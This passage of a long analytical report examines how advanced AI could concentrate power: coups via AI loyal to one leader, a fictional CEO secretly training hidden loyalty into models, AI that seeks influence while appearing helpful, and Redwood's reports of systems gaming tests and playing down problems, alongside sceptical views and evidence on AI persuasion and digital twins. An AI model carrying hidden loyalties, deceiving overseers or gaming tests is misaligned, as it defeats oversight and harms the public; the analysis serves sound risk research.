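Even dictators need soldiers, clerks and workers, and these people can refuse to help. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys only that leader. Armies would probably be cautious about adopting such AI, but fear of a rival power could make them adopt it hastily. A head of state who formally commands the armed forces could also reasonably argue that military AI should follow the head of state's orders.

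The head of an AI company could build systems that appear to serve their users but secretly serve that person. Once AI does most of the company's research, few employees would be able to notice, and each generation of AI could build the same hidden loyalty into the next. Security concerns could also give a few people a reason to keep the most capable AI to themselves. They could then use it to plan, hack or design weapons in ways nobody else could match.

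Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, almost none of them in mature democracies. Soldiers in those democracies stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Their record is good evidence about how human armies behave, but much weaker evidence about how automated ones would. A plotter also wouldn't need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the others from intervening.

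Two of Forethought's fictional scenarios use persuasion, and detailed models of people matter much more in the first than in the second. In the first, a head of state's party wins huge majorities with carefully adjusted messages and targeted campaigns, which knowledge of individual voters would help with. He later dissolves the legislature. In the second, most military personnel rely on the same AI for strategic advice. Plotters hack it so that it tells all of these personnel that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This deception depends on everyone trusting the same source, and the plotters don't need to know anything about individual officers.

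The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks the concentration of power through AI among the world's most pressing problems. Its *Extreme power concentration* considers outright power grabs, companies that grow so rich they can bypass governments, and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening. In one example, which closely resembles the lender's campaign, AI could make an intensive, personal effort to win over each member of the US Congress, including offers of money and superhuman help with re-election. Such offers are closer to buying votes than to persuasion, so a person model would be useful mainly for working out what each member would accept in exchange for a vote.

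80,000 Hours rates the overall danger very highly, but it is unsure how powerful these techniques would be. It thinks interfering with people's understanding probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration of power by itself.

### The company head who takes over quietly

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a more detailed scenario, which is fictional and begins in July 2027. The CEO of OpenBrain, an AI company, fears that the government will push him aside. He has private use of an AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. He uses a hunt for spies as a pretext to get a few submissive employees to give him access to the company's systems. Copies of his AI then corrupt the training of OpenBrain's next model so that it appears to follow the company's rules but serves him.

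The government soon sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access. By then the AI that the committee is supposed to oversee already works for him. The AI talks committee members out of their own plans to gain power and helps persuade the government to shut down rival AI projects. Later, when it runs most social media feeds, it promotes flattering stories about him. One of his allies wins the 2028 presidential election, and he becomes the real ruler behind the new president.

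Persuasion plays a large part in this AI Futures story, but only after the hidden loyalty is in place. The story puts the company head in "an essentially winning position" at that point, before his AI has persuaded anyone outside the company.

AI Futures team members' guesses at the probability that a company head uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 30% likely would multiply these figures by 0.7, which gives 1.4% to 14%. The guesses cover only a single company head, and the team considers the danger larger if small groups are included.

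The scenario assumes that one company has a commanding lead, that its head wants power, and that developers can give an AI the goals they intend but nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a tension in the last assumption, since it is unclear how the company head would know that his secret training had worked if nobody can check an AI's goals.

The main objection to all these accounts is that people who already have power would fight to keep it. In a democracy these include voters, journalists and civil society groups, and 80,000 Hours accepts that they may well succeed. AI's abilities might also level off, and would-be dictators might be afraid to rely on a system that could turn on them. But people can resist only if they notice in time, and AI research inside a company can be fast and secret.

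Forethought proposes independent audits for hidden loyalties, strict limits on access to AI systems, and several suppliers for military AI. A determined leader might remove some of these protections. Forethought replies that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms by itself, and that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

If the lender's story were a power grab of this kind, the lender might be only a way to reach the regulator. Suppose both organisations use AI from the same developer, whose head has secretly made it loyal to him. The AI writes the lender's letters and summarises them for officials. It would help to defeat the cap if the developer's head wanted that, but if he wanted a grateful regulator, it would let the cap through, even though the lender would lose $300 million a year. Repeated losses for the lender would suggest that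 somebody else was in charge. Investigators would also have a person to look for, and might find traces in the training data, the code or the access records.

### An AI with aims of its own

The older fear is that the AI itself would seek power. *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* makes the case that if AI that could disempower humanity can be built, somebody will build it, because the incentives are strong and coordination is hard. It adds that some of this AI will have goals its designers didn't intend, because getting the goals right is difficult and many developers will be trying. Such an AI would try to take power because, as Eisenpress also argued, power helps with almost any goal. In Eisenpress's example, however, managers chose the AI's goal.

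In the second half of his 2019 essay, Christiano suggested how such a goal could arise. Developers train AI by trying many variations and keeping those that score well. A system whose goal was to gain influence would have reason to score well, because people give more work to systems that do. During training, it could look exactly like a system whose only goal was to do the job. Favouring systems that seem nice wouldn't solve the problem, since seeming nice would then be the best way to gain influence.

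In Christiano's account, these systems are useful at first, earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. They change their behaviour only when society depends on them too heavily to recover from many of them failing at once, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. Christiano also describes a less dramatic outcome, in which leaders keep their formal authority but one day find that their orders have no effect.

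According to *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, training already produces systems that routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or playing down problems. Redwood uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and tests. Its related article, *Fitness-Seekers*, describes one version close to Christiano's worry, an AI whose basic aim is to be selected so that it can influence the work AI does in the real world.

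Redwood also describes the misbehaviour of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent". This misbehaviour is good evidence that training can produce unintended motives, but much weaker evidence that a system would pursue a plan for years or care about controlling a government.

Christiano raised another objection to his own account. Training changes systems gradually, so a system may already be trying to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. He replied that even a clever system may understand its intended goal imperfectly. Training could then raise its score as easily by making it seek influence slightly more as by improving its understanding of the goal. He didn't know how often this would happen, but he found it "very plausible" that it would happen by default.

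In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano accepted that an AI might scheme to outwit people, but said the most likely dangers involve a world where very few humans understand the most important fields. An AI wouldn't need to be extraordinarily persuasive then, because hardly anyone could check what it told them.

Suppose the lender's system has acquired the aim of being used as widely as possible. It raises the lender's profit so that the lender will keep using it. When the regulator proposes the cap, the system might fight the proposal. It might also write such fair and useful analysis that the regulator decides to use the system too, even if the cap then passes. Its models of people would help it win officials' trust and predict which engineer was likely to examine its records.

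A system that maximised profit might also give up some money now to earn more later, so one such sacrifice would be weak evidence that it had a different objective. If the system kept giving up profit to gain wider use, with no prospect of earning the money back, a profit objective would no longer explain its behaviour.

### How the accounts compare

| | Profit objective | Gradual disempowerment | Human power grab | AI with its own aims |
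|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the aim** | A company's AI system, which managers told to raise profit | Nobody | A leader or small group | The AI, against its developers' intentions |
| **What person models contribute** | A large part of the system's advantage over customers and officials | Better management, marketing and prediction of unrest | Targeted campaigns and offers, but rarely the decisive step | One way to win trust and avoid detection |
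| **Where the power comes from** | Access to people, and an institution that relies on the system | Institutions that no longer need people's work, taxes or consent | AI that replaces people who could refuse, or that only a few can use | Wide use of AI that people can't check or do without |
| **How fast it happens** | Over years, one decision at a time | Gradually, with no clear turning point | Possibly within months once AI does AI research | A slow build-up, then perhaps a sudden break |
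| **First visible sign** | Many decisions that favour the firm whatever the evidence | State revenue moving from workers to AI companies | Unusual access to unmonitored AI, or missing records | Small failures in which AI pursues something nobody asked for |
| **Main remedy** | Change the objective, limit access to officials, measure political effects | Ease competition, tax AI, strengthen democracy | Audits, shared access, several suppliers | Better training and monitoring, less dependence on AI |

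Some warning signs are easier to see than others. Any newspaper can check where a government gets its revenue. Only people inside an AI company would see that records were missing, and the company head in the AI Futures story had cover for what he was doing. In the lender's case, no single decision by the regulator would be enough to serve as a warning.

The accounts might be easier to tell apart if the regulator, having dropped the cap, considered requiring all lenders to use AI from an approved supplier. This rule would cost the lender $20 million a year and benefit the company that built its system. A system that maximised the lender's profit would oppose the rule. A system secretly loyal to that company's head would support it, and one with the goal of being used more widely might too. If the real cause were competition among lenders and a government that no longer needed borrowers, the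 lender's system would make little difference.

This test can't distinguish an AI that secretly serves the head of a company from one that only pretends to. The AI Futures Project notes that the two look basically identical from the outside until the AI turns on him. He might not know which kind he had either, and the writers hope this will deter some people from trying to make an AI secretly loyal to them.

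The processes these accounts describe could also combine. Kulveit and colleagues describe companies that use their economic power to shape policy and public opinion, and so gain more economic power. The lender's system would be one small part of that process. If AI makes campaigns cheap enough that even minor rules are worth fighting, as in the earlier lobbying calculation, every large firm might use its system to fight them at once. The regulator could then lose control without any single system gaining it.

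A profit-driven system could also help an ambitious person gain power. Once the regulator relies on unchecked figures from the lender's system, anyone who can give the system orders can mislead the regulator. Suppose the lender's chief executive discovers this and uses it, first to protect the lender and later to damage a rival or help a political ally. The executive would then be seizing power through a weakness that arose as an unintended side effect of seeking profit, without any change in the technology.

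Some remedies for one danger make another worse. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for company heads to seize power but easier for officials. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about relying on the state to share out the wealth that AI produces. In the lender's case, a legislature might let the finance minister inspect the system and change its instructions. This would be a reasonable defence against a system whose only objective is profit, but it would also give the minister a way to reach several million borrowers and predictions of how each would respond.

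## The case that institutions would withstand it

A sceptic can accept that the lender's system would be clever, well informed about people and aimed at defeating the cap, and still expect the regulator to adopt the cap. The sceptic expects obstacles outside the system to stop it, because organisations change slowly, the public takes little notice, opponents fight back, and the regulator has legal powers that a lender cannot gain through persuasion.

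### AI as normal technology

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They put electricity and the internet in the same category, so the word doesn't imply that AI is minor.

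Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that AI will change society slowly. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting those products, and they expect the largest effects on society to take decades. A laboratory can release a better model within months, but a hospital or regulator that adopts it has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

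If they are right, the regulator is unlikely to start taking its figures from the lender's system in the second year, as it did in the earlier story. But commercial uses can spread much faster than public ones, as the first 200 days of advertising in ChatGPT showed. Slow adoption would make the regulator less likely to depend on the lender's AI, but it could also leave the regulator's ten lawyers answering a thousand machine-written objections by hand.

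Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that intelligence by itself brings power. In the guide they write that many limits on AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. The lender's system might predict every official's behavior perfectly and still have no vote on the regulator's board. People's abilities also grow with their tools, so better AI would help the regulator's analysts as well as the lender.

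They made the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic writing as oliviahelens replies that the prediction is already failing for both tasks. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic some support on persuasion. It found that AI was more persuasive in conversation than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Those conversations concerned policy questions and gifts to charity, so they don't settle whether AI can persuade people to act against their own self-interest. That question may not matter much in the lender's story, because an official who drops the cap harms borrowers and may lose nothing personally.

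The rest of the argument is that control is spread over many bodies. Narayanan and Kapoor see a long causal chain between an AI's capabilities and its effects on society, with many points where people can intervene. The lender's lawyers, board and AI supplier could intervene, as could a rival firm, the regulator's staff, a court and the legislature. If each has only a 30% chance of noticing and stopping the slanted briefings, and the seven act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%.

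That figure depends heavily on the seven being independent. If they all read summaries written by the same AI, or all assume that somebody else is checking, they could fail together, and the chance of stopping the system could fall almost to 30%. Kulveit and colleagues claim that institutions can make one another worse, which would mean the checks are not independent.

The two camps disagree most about how long the present limits will last. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and will become so capable that arguments about what it can't do no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement would not remove limits outside the system. But they acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does begin improving itself.

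### Reaching people is harder than persuading them

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI systems are very good persuaders. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness "actually the 'easy' part". Most of the evidence that AI is persuasive comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. A political campaign has to get someone's attention first, and then change a view they may have held for years.

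Few people seem willing to give that attention. In one case, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*. If the lender invited five million borrowers to such a conversation and they responded at the same rate, about 46,000 would accept. If one in ten of them changed their minds, the lender would win over about 4,600 people, or about one borrower in 1,100.

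The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching voters, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The lender's $5 million would therefore win over roughly 67,000 to 104,000 voters instead of 50,000. This saving is useful but much smaller than the tenfold saving in the earlier table, which assumed that AI could do most of the work of a campaign aimed at officials.

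Simon's argument is strong for campaigns that need to win over the public, but weaker for those that need only a few officials. The lender doesn't have to buy the attention of the regulator's staff, who read its letters as part of their job, or of borrowers, who open its payment reminders because they owe it money. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. A briefing that left out one unfavourable figure would be manipulation, and the official reading it might have no settled view to overcome.

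### Opponents and outside checks

Political persuaders usually face other persuaders. If the lender's system lowers the cap's chance of adoption by 10 percentage points and a consumer group's system raises it by 8, the net effect is a 2-point drop. When both sides get better tools, their efforts can grow while the result hardly changes. Among the energy lobbyists Kang studied, though, opposing efforts cancelled only about a fifth of the direct effects.

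Competing influence cancels out only when opponents have similar reach and a reason to fight. Consumer groups would probably defend an interest-rate cap, but they might not notice a change to the deadline for answering complaints, and every lender would be on the same side of that issue. So rivalry best protects large, well-known decisions. An opponent also can't help much if it can't see what the lender told the regulator.

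Elections, courts and competitors can also punish abuse after it happens. Voters can elect a legislature that replaces the regulator's board. A court can overturn a decision that rested on false figures. A rival lender that has lost customers to deceptive reminders has a reason to complain and to fund a lawsuit. They can all act without understanding how the AI works, which is an important advantage over safeguards that depend on reading its reasoning.

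But somebody has to notice the harm in time. In the Southern California case, the newspaper report came out months after the air quality board had voted. Such late exposure can embarrass the people behind a campaign and help prevent the next one, but it doesn't restore the lost rule.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

American politics recently provided a rough test of whether a rich industry could get the regulation it wanted. Two networks of super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, dominated the AI industry's campaigning. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen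 and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other candidate in a competitive general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

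The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the opponents of regulation had not defeated Bores's policy. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

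Win rates for these groups can be misleading because they put much of their money on candidates who were almost certain to win. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) looked only at competitive races and counted the AI and cryptocurrency industries together. The side those industries backed lost nine of the first twelve races that had a result. Cryptocurrency groups supplied most of that money, so the count is better evidence about corporate money in general than about the AI industry.

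Voters were even clearer about data centres. Stan reports that they went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres also helped Democrats win control of Congress.

This is encouraging for the sceptics, because a wealthy industry picked its targets and spent heavily, yet voters often did the opposite of what it wanted. In the South Carolina race, an opponent made a slogan out of the industry's support.

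The elections are a weak test of the lender's story, though. No public evidence shows that AI systems with detailed models of individual voters ran these campaigns. Human strategists appear to have bought political advertising in the ordinary way, so we can't tell from the results how well such systems would have done. The data-centre measures were about local costs, such as electricity bills and water. Someone can vote against a nearby data centre without having an opinion on how governments should regulate AI, and it would be hard to make a higher bill attractive through advertising. Democrats also did well nationally, so many of the losing Republicans would probably have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

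An election is also an unusually hard institution to capture. Millions of people vote, they hear from both sides, and journalists investigate who is funding the campaigns. A regulator deciding the wording of a disclosure form has none of these protections. Lobbying money can also buy influence without winning a seat. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, notes that much of the cryptocurrency groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. The November losses have reduced that fear, which supports the sceptics, but no count of votes had ever measured it.

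### Influence that nobody notices

People who take the lender's story seriously reply that voters resisted influence they could see. Voters knew that an AI group was supporting Graham, and Andrews could use that support against her. Nothing in the lender's reminders would show borrowers that an AI was trying to influence them. A borrower who reads each month that the regulator has made loans expensive would see nothing to resist, because the message looks like an explanation of a bill.

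This reply is correct about the elections, but it doesn't show that hidden influence works. The most direct test so far suggests that it may be weak. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot that quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy moved them by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single open attempt moved them by 21 points. The chatbot could argue only when the subject came up naturally, so the sceptics' point about scarce attention applies even to people who talk to an AI every day.

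Kalla's result counts against the idea that secrecy makes persuasion powerful. It is less informative about a regulator, because the participants were ordinary users giving opinions on policy, whereas the lender's system would supply officials with the figures they use in their work. A shift of one point could also matter in a very close election if a single system pushed every user in the same direction. Kalla's chatbot did not do this, since it argued against whatever each person already believed.

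In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) accepts that AI's social influence is within the human range today but thinks it is reasonably likely to go well beyond that range soon. Linch also counts building relationships and directing people's attention as influence, along with argument. Experiments that measure opinions before and after a conversation could miss much of this.

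The claim that AI systems could gain control over institutions becomes impossible to refute if visible failures are dismissed because they were visible, and the lack of visible successes is dismissed because success would be hidden. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes the sceptics' case that every political campaign and intelligence agency can already buy AI that persuades better than experts in studies, so if it worked equally well outside studies, some of the effects should be showing by now.

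### What would change each side's mind

Researchers could inform both sides by following 200 disputes over minor lending rules, 100 involving firms whose AI systems handle both customers and regulators and 100 involving similar firms without such systems. If the firms with AI won 62 disputes and the others won 60, those worried about AI control would have good reason to worry less. Sceptics would have to explain why the usual checks had failed if the firms with AI won 85.

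Even 85 wins would show that the firms had influence, but not that they had control, because they might have made better arguments. The sceptics should change their minds if those firms kept winning disputes where independent evidence strongly favoured the rule, and if new directors and new elections made no difference. They should also be troubled if, in a field trial, an AI that knew its users well caused large, lasting changes in their political views without the users noticing.

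The speed of adoption also matters to Narayanan and Kapoor. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan said a general-purpose assistant that worked straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would count against his view. Assistants that carry out actions in dozens of other apps have moved some way towards that. The lender's story would have clearer support if regulators handed important work to AI within a year or two and dropped the human checks.

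The worried side should lower its estimate of the risk if trials like Kalla's kept finding small effects with stronger models that had detailed information about each person, and on officials as well as ordinary users, or if regulators that relied on AI regularly ruled against the firms supplying it. Researchers can't yet check most of this, because firms don't have to disclose which of their letters and customer messages an AI wrote, or what that AI was set up to maximise.

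## How well AI can predict a particular person

If the lender's system can't predict people well, it has little advantage over an ordinary lobbyist with a large budget. Researchers have mostly tested such predictions with *digital twins*, which are language models given data about a real person and instructed to answer as that person would.

To build a digital twin of a volunteer, researchers collect information about the person, usually through a long survey or interview. They put the answers or transcript into a prompt, tell the model to imitate the volunteer, and ask it a question that the volunteer has answered separately. They then compare the two answers. No set of data captures a whole person, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as "a lossy representation".

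Companies more often use logs of behaviour to predict what people will do. A lender can train a model on millions of borrowers' records to estimate how likely someone is to pay after a reminder. This works when many earlier customers have faced the same choice. A twin can predict responses to situations nobody has faced before, such as a certain official's reaction to an interest-rate cap of 28%. The lender would probably use both methods, since it has detailed logs on its borrowers but only letters, speeches and meeting minutes from officials.

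### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose a lender asks 100 borrowers whether they trust the regulator, and 80 say yes. A system that guesses "yes" for everyone is right 80% of the time, but its guesses give no information about how one borrower differs from another.

Another system guesses "no" for 24 borrowers, 12 of whom did say no. It is also right about 68 of the borrowers who said yes, so it also scores 80%. But half of the borrowers it picked out distrust the regulator, compared with a fifth of all borrowers. This makes it more useful for finding distrustful borrowers, even though it is no more accurate.

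Correlation across people shows the difference, because it measures whether people with higher predicted answers also tend to give higher real answers. A correlation of 1 means the predictions and the answers rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation is about 0.42 for the system that picked out 24 borrowers and effectively zero for the one that always guesses "yes", which treats everyone alike.

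### A test with 164 outcomes

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues made digital twins of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and background. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

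Accuracy here depends on how far the twin's answer was from the person's. If someone chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by one of six possible steps and scored 0.833.

| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
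| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, only random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full data improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The full data did improve the correlation, so the twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.2 to the one between height and intelligence. If the answers follow a bell curve, a twin with that correlation would correctly pick which of two random people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

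Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, helped little, and the highest correlation from any version was 0.232. Correlations were lower on political questions, where the lender's system would most need to be accurate. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, so they might work less well on borrowers who struggle to pay.

### A more hopeful result

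An earlier project reported much better predictions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. (The lead researcher, Joon Sung Park, is not the Park who wrote about AI deception.) The paper's original version reported that the AI twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, about 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later.

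A revised version from November 2026 used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added simpler methods for comparison. Always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, twins based on demographic facts were right 60.4% of the time, and twins with both interview and survey data were right 72.8% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

Dividing a twin's score by people's own consistency makes the twin look better than it is, because a system that always chose the most common answer would still get about 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that system's score before division and people's own consistency the twins closed. They closed 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points, or about two-thirds, which shows substantial knowledge of individuals. On questions with ordered answers, the correlation across people was 0.64, far above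 the 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found.

Much of this gap probably comes from the kinds of questions asked. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, point out that Park's interviews covered many of the same subjects as the test, including politics, values and family. Park and colleagues removed overlapping questions, but acknowledge that the interviews still contain the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng's volunteers faced new situations, often involving subjects the earlier survey had barely touched.

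The interviews and surveys also failed to improve predictions of what people did with real money. Park's volunteers played five economic games, in which they chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger. None of the twins built from prompts predicted these choices more closely than guessing the average. The twins' choices were too much like those of someone trying to maximise earnings. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar problem in tests of human error. An irrelevant number usually pulls people's estimates towards it, but several models nearly always gave the correct figure when asked how many African countries there are.

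### Relevant data matters more than a lot of data

An assistant such as ChatGPT may have years of a user's conversations, far more data than a two-hour interview provides. But the amount of data seems to matter less than its relevance to the question. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, prediction accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Deng and colleagues studied homeowners who might buy windows and doors. They built AI twins of them from 293 interviews and used the twins to predict each person's reactions to real commercials, mailers and advertising claims. The twins predicted better with interviews than with demographic facts. Interviews in which an AI asked follow-up questions drew out longer and deeper answers, but worked no better than fixed lists of questions. Giving a twin the person's response to one similar item did improve its predictions of that person's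 ratings.

Most of what people write is less useful for predicting them than a good interview. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to fill in a personality questionnaire as those people would. Neither the posts nor longer extracts from them consistently improved the answers. The models tended to predict a middling personality, which is close for most people but wrong for those at the extremes. The models tested included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so today's best models may make better predictions from the same posts.

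Zhang and Ma used the same survey data as Peng and found accuracy of 68% to 72% across 17 tasks. But most correlations with individual answers were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. When the task was to predict personality, selected facts that were closely related did nearly as well as the complete data. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports that a system worked on new people and new products, but only within a single pricing task.

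The lender's system should therefore predict borrowing better than voting. Its records show how a borrower responded to the last five loan offers but may contain nothing about their views on regulators. An assistant that had discussed debt and politics with the same borrower would be better equipped to predict both.

Businesses are buying AI "twins" of real consumers. Simile, a startup based on Park's research, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*). Its customers include CVS Health, which used 400,000 twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile eventually wants to model everyone on Earth. PYMNTS's *Banks Replace Real Customers With AI Clones for Product Testing* (2026) reports that JPMorgan and U.S. Bank also test products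 on AI-generated consumers. These sales and investments show that companies want cheap predictions, but they are poor evidence of accuracy, since a bank can save months of recruiting customers for tests even if its twins are only roughly right. Simile advertises accuracy of 85% to 99%, but Dina notes that this is the company's own figure.

### Predicting when people will change their minds

Someone who wants to influence an official needs to know what the official thinks now and how they would react to new situations. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI could predict both. The researchers asked 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, and used a chatbot to draw out the reasons for their views. To test reactions to new situations, they asked, for example, how a person's opinion of cameras would change if the footage were kept for only two days and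 checked only after a problem.

| | Present beliefs | Answers in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| The same people, asked again two weeks later | 85% | 86% |
| Best AI system | 78% | 69% |
| Always the most common answer | 66% | 58% |

For the new situations, a prediction counted as correct if it was within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. Even so, the best system was 17 points below people's own consistency, compared with 7 points for present beliefs. The figures for people's own consistency come from only 13 volunteers, so they are rough.

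The models' main weakness was failing to predict when a person's view would change. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether someone's answer would change only 49% of the time. When it did detect a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. Giving the models more of a person's interview made almost no difference to these predictions.

Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a person's interview on one subject and asked about that person's beliefs on another. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 59%, about what it achieved with demographic facts alone. A model of a person that predicts well on one subject may add little to demographic facts on another.

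*HugAgent* covers only hypothetical changes in belief that people reported themselves, and nobody tried to persuade them. The strongest models it tested are about a year old. Newer ones may do better, but general ability poorly predicted how well models scored on the test. A small Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-5.1 at predicting people's present beliefs.

Whether a borrower will default depends partly on events that even a perfect model of the borrower's mind wouldn't include, such as an employer closing or a child falling ill. The best-known test of predicting such outcomes is the Fragile Families Challenge, which published its results in 2020. In it, 160 teams used thousands of facts about American families to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, including school grades and eviction. The best predictions were only slightly better than those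 of a simple model with four variables. The teams worked before today's language models existed, but more capable models still can't use facts that nobody has recorded.

### What an influencer needs to know

An influencer doesn't have to foresee someone's whole life, only how that person will respond to a particular action. Even this differs from predicting what the person will do. Suppose the lender wants borrowers to write to the regulator and oppose the cap. It could ask any of 1,000 borrowers, who fall into four groups:

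| Group | Number of borrowers | Write if left alone? | Write if asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would write anyway | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Would never write | 700 | No | No |
| Would write only if asked | 150 | No | Yes |
| Put off by the request | 50 | Yes | No |

If the lender does nothing, the regulator gets 150 letters. If the lender asks everyone to write, the regulator gets 250, because the request prompts 150 more people to write but puts off 50 who would have written anyway. The best plan is to ask only the 150 people who would write only if asked, which produces 300 letters.

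Now suppose the system can predict perfectly who would write without being asked, and the lender sends its request to those 150 people. The request offends 50 of them, who then don't write. The regulator receives 100 letters, a third fewer than if the lender had done nothing. The system correctly predicted who would write without a request, but it had no information about how a request would change their behaviour.

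In principle, a twin could predict whether the borrower would write if left alone and whether the borrower would write if asked. The lender could then look for people whose two predictions differ. But either prediction may be wrong, and *HugAgent* suggests that models are especially poor at detecting the difference. *A digital twin should make a risky claim* (De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model should be called a "digital twin" only if researchers can update it, test it against interventions and show when it fails. Most of the studies above compare answers to questions, so they don't meet that standard.

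In a recent test that came closer, a bank used twins to help choose how to present offers. It compared the results with those of its usual messages in two field experiments with about 330,000 customers in total. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing, with mixed lessons* that acceptances rose by 6% for credit cards and 25% for moving salary payments to the bank. These are relative increases, so if 40 customers in 1,000 would normally have moved their salary payments, a 25% increase would make it 50.

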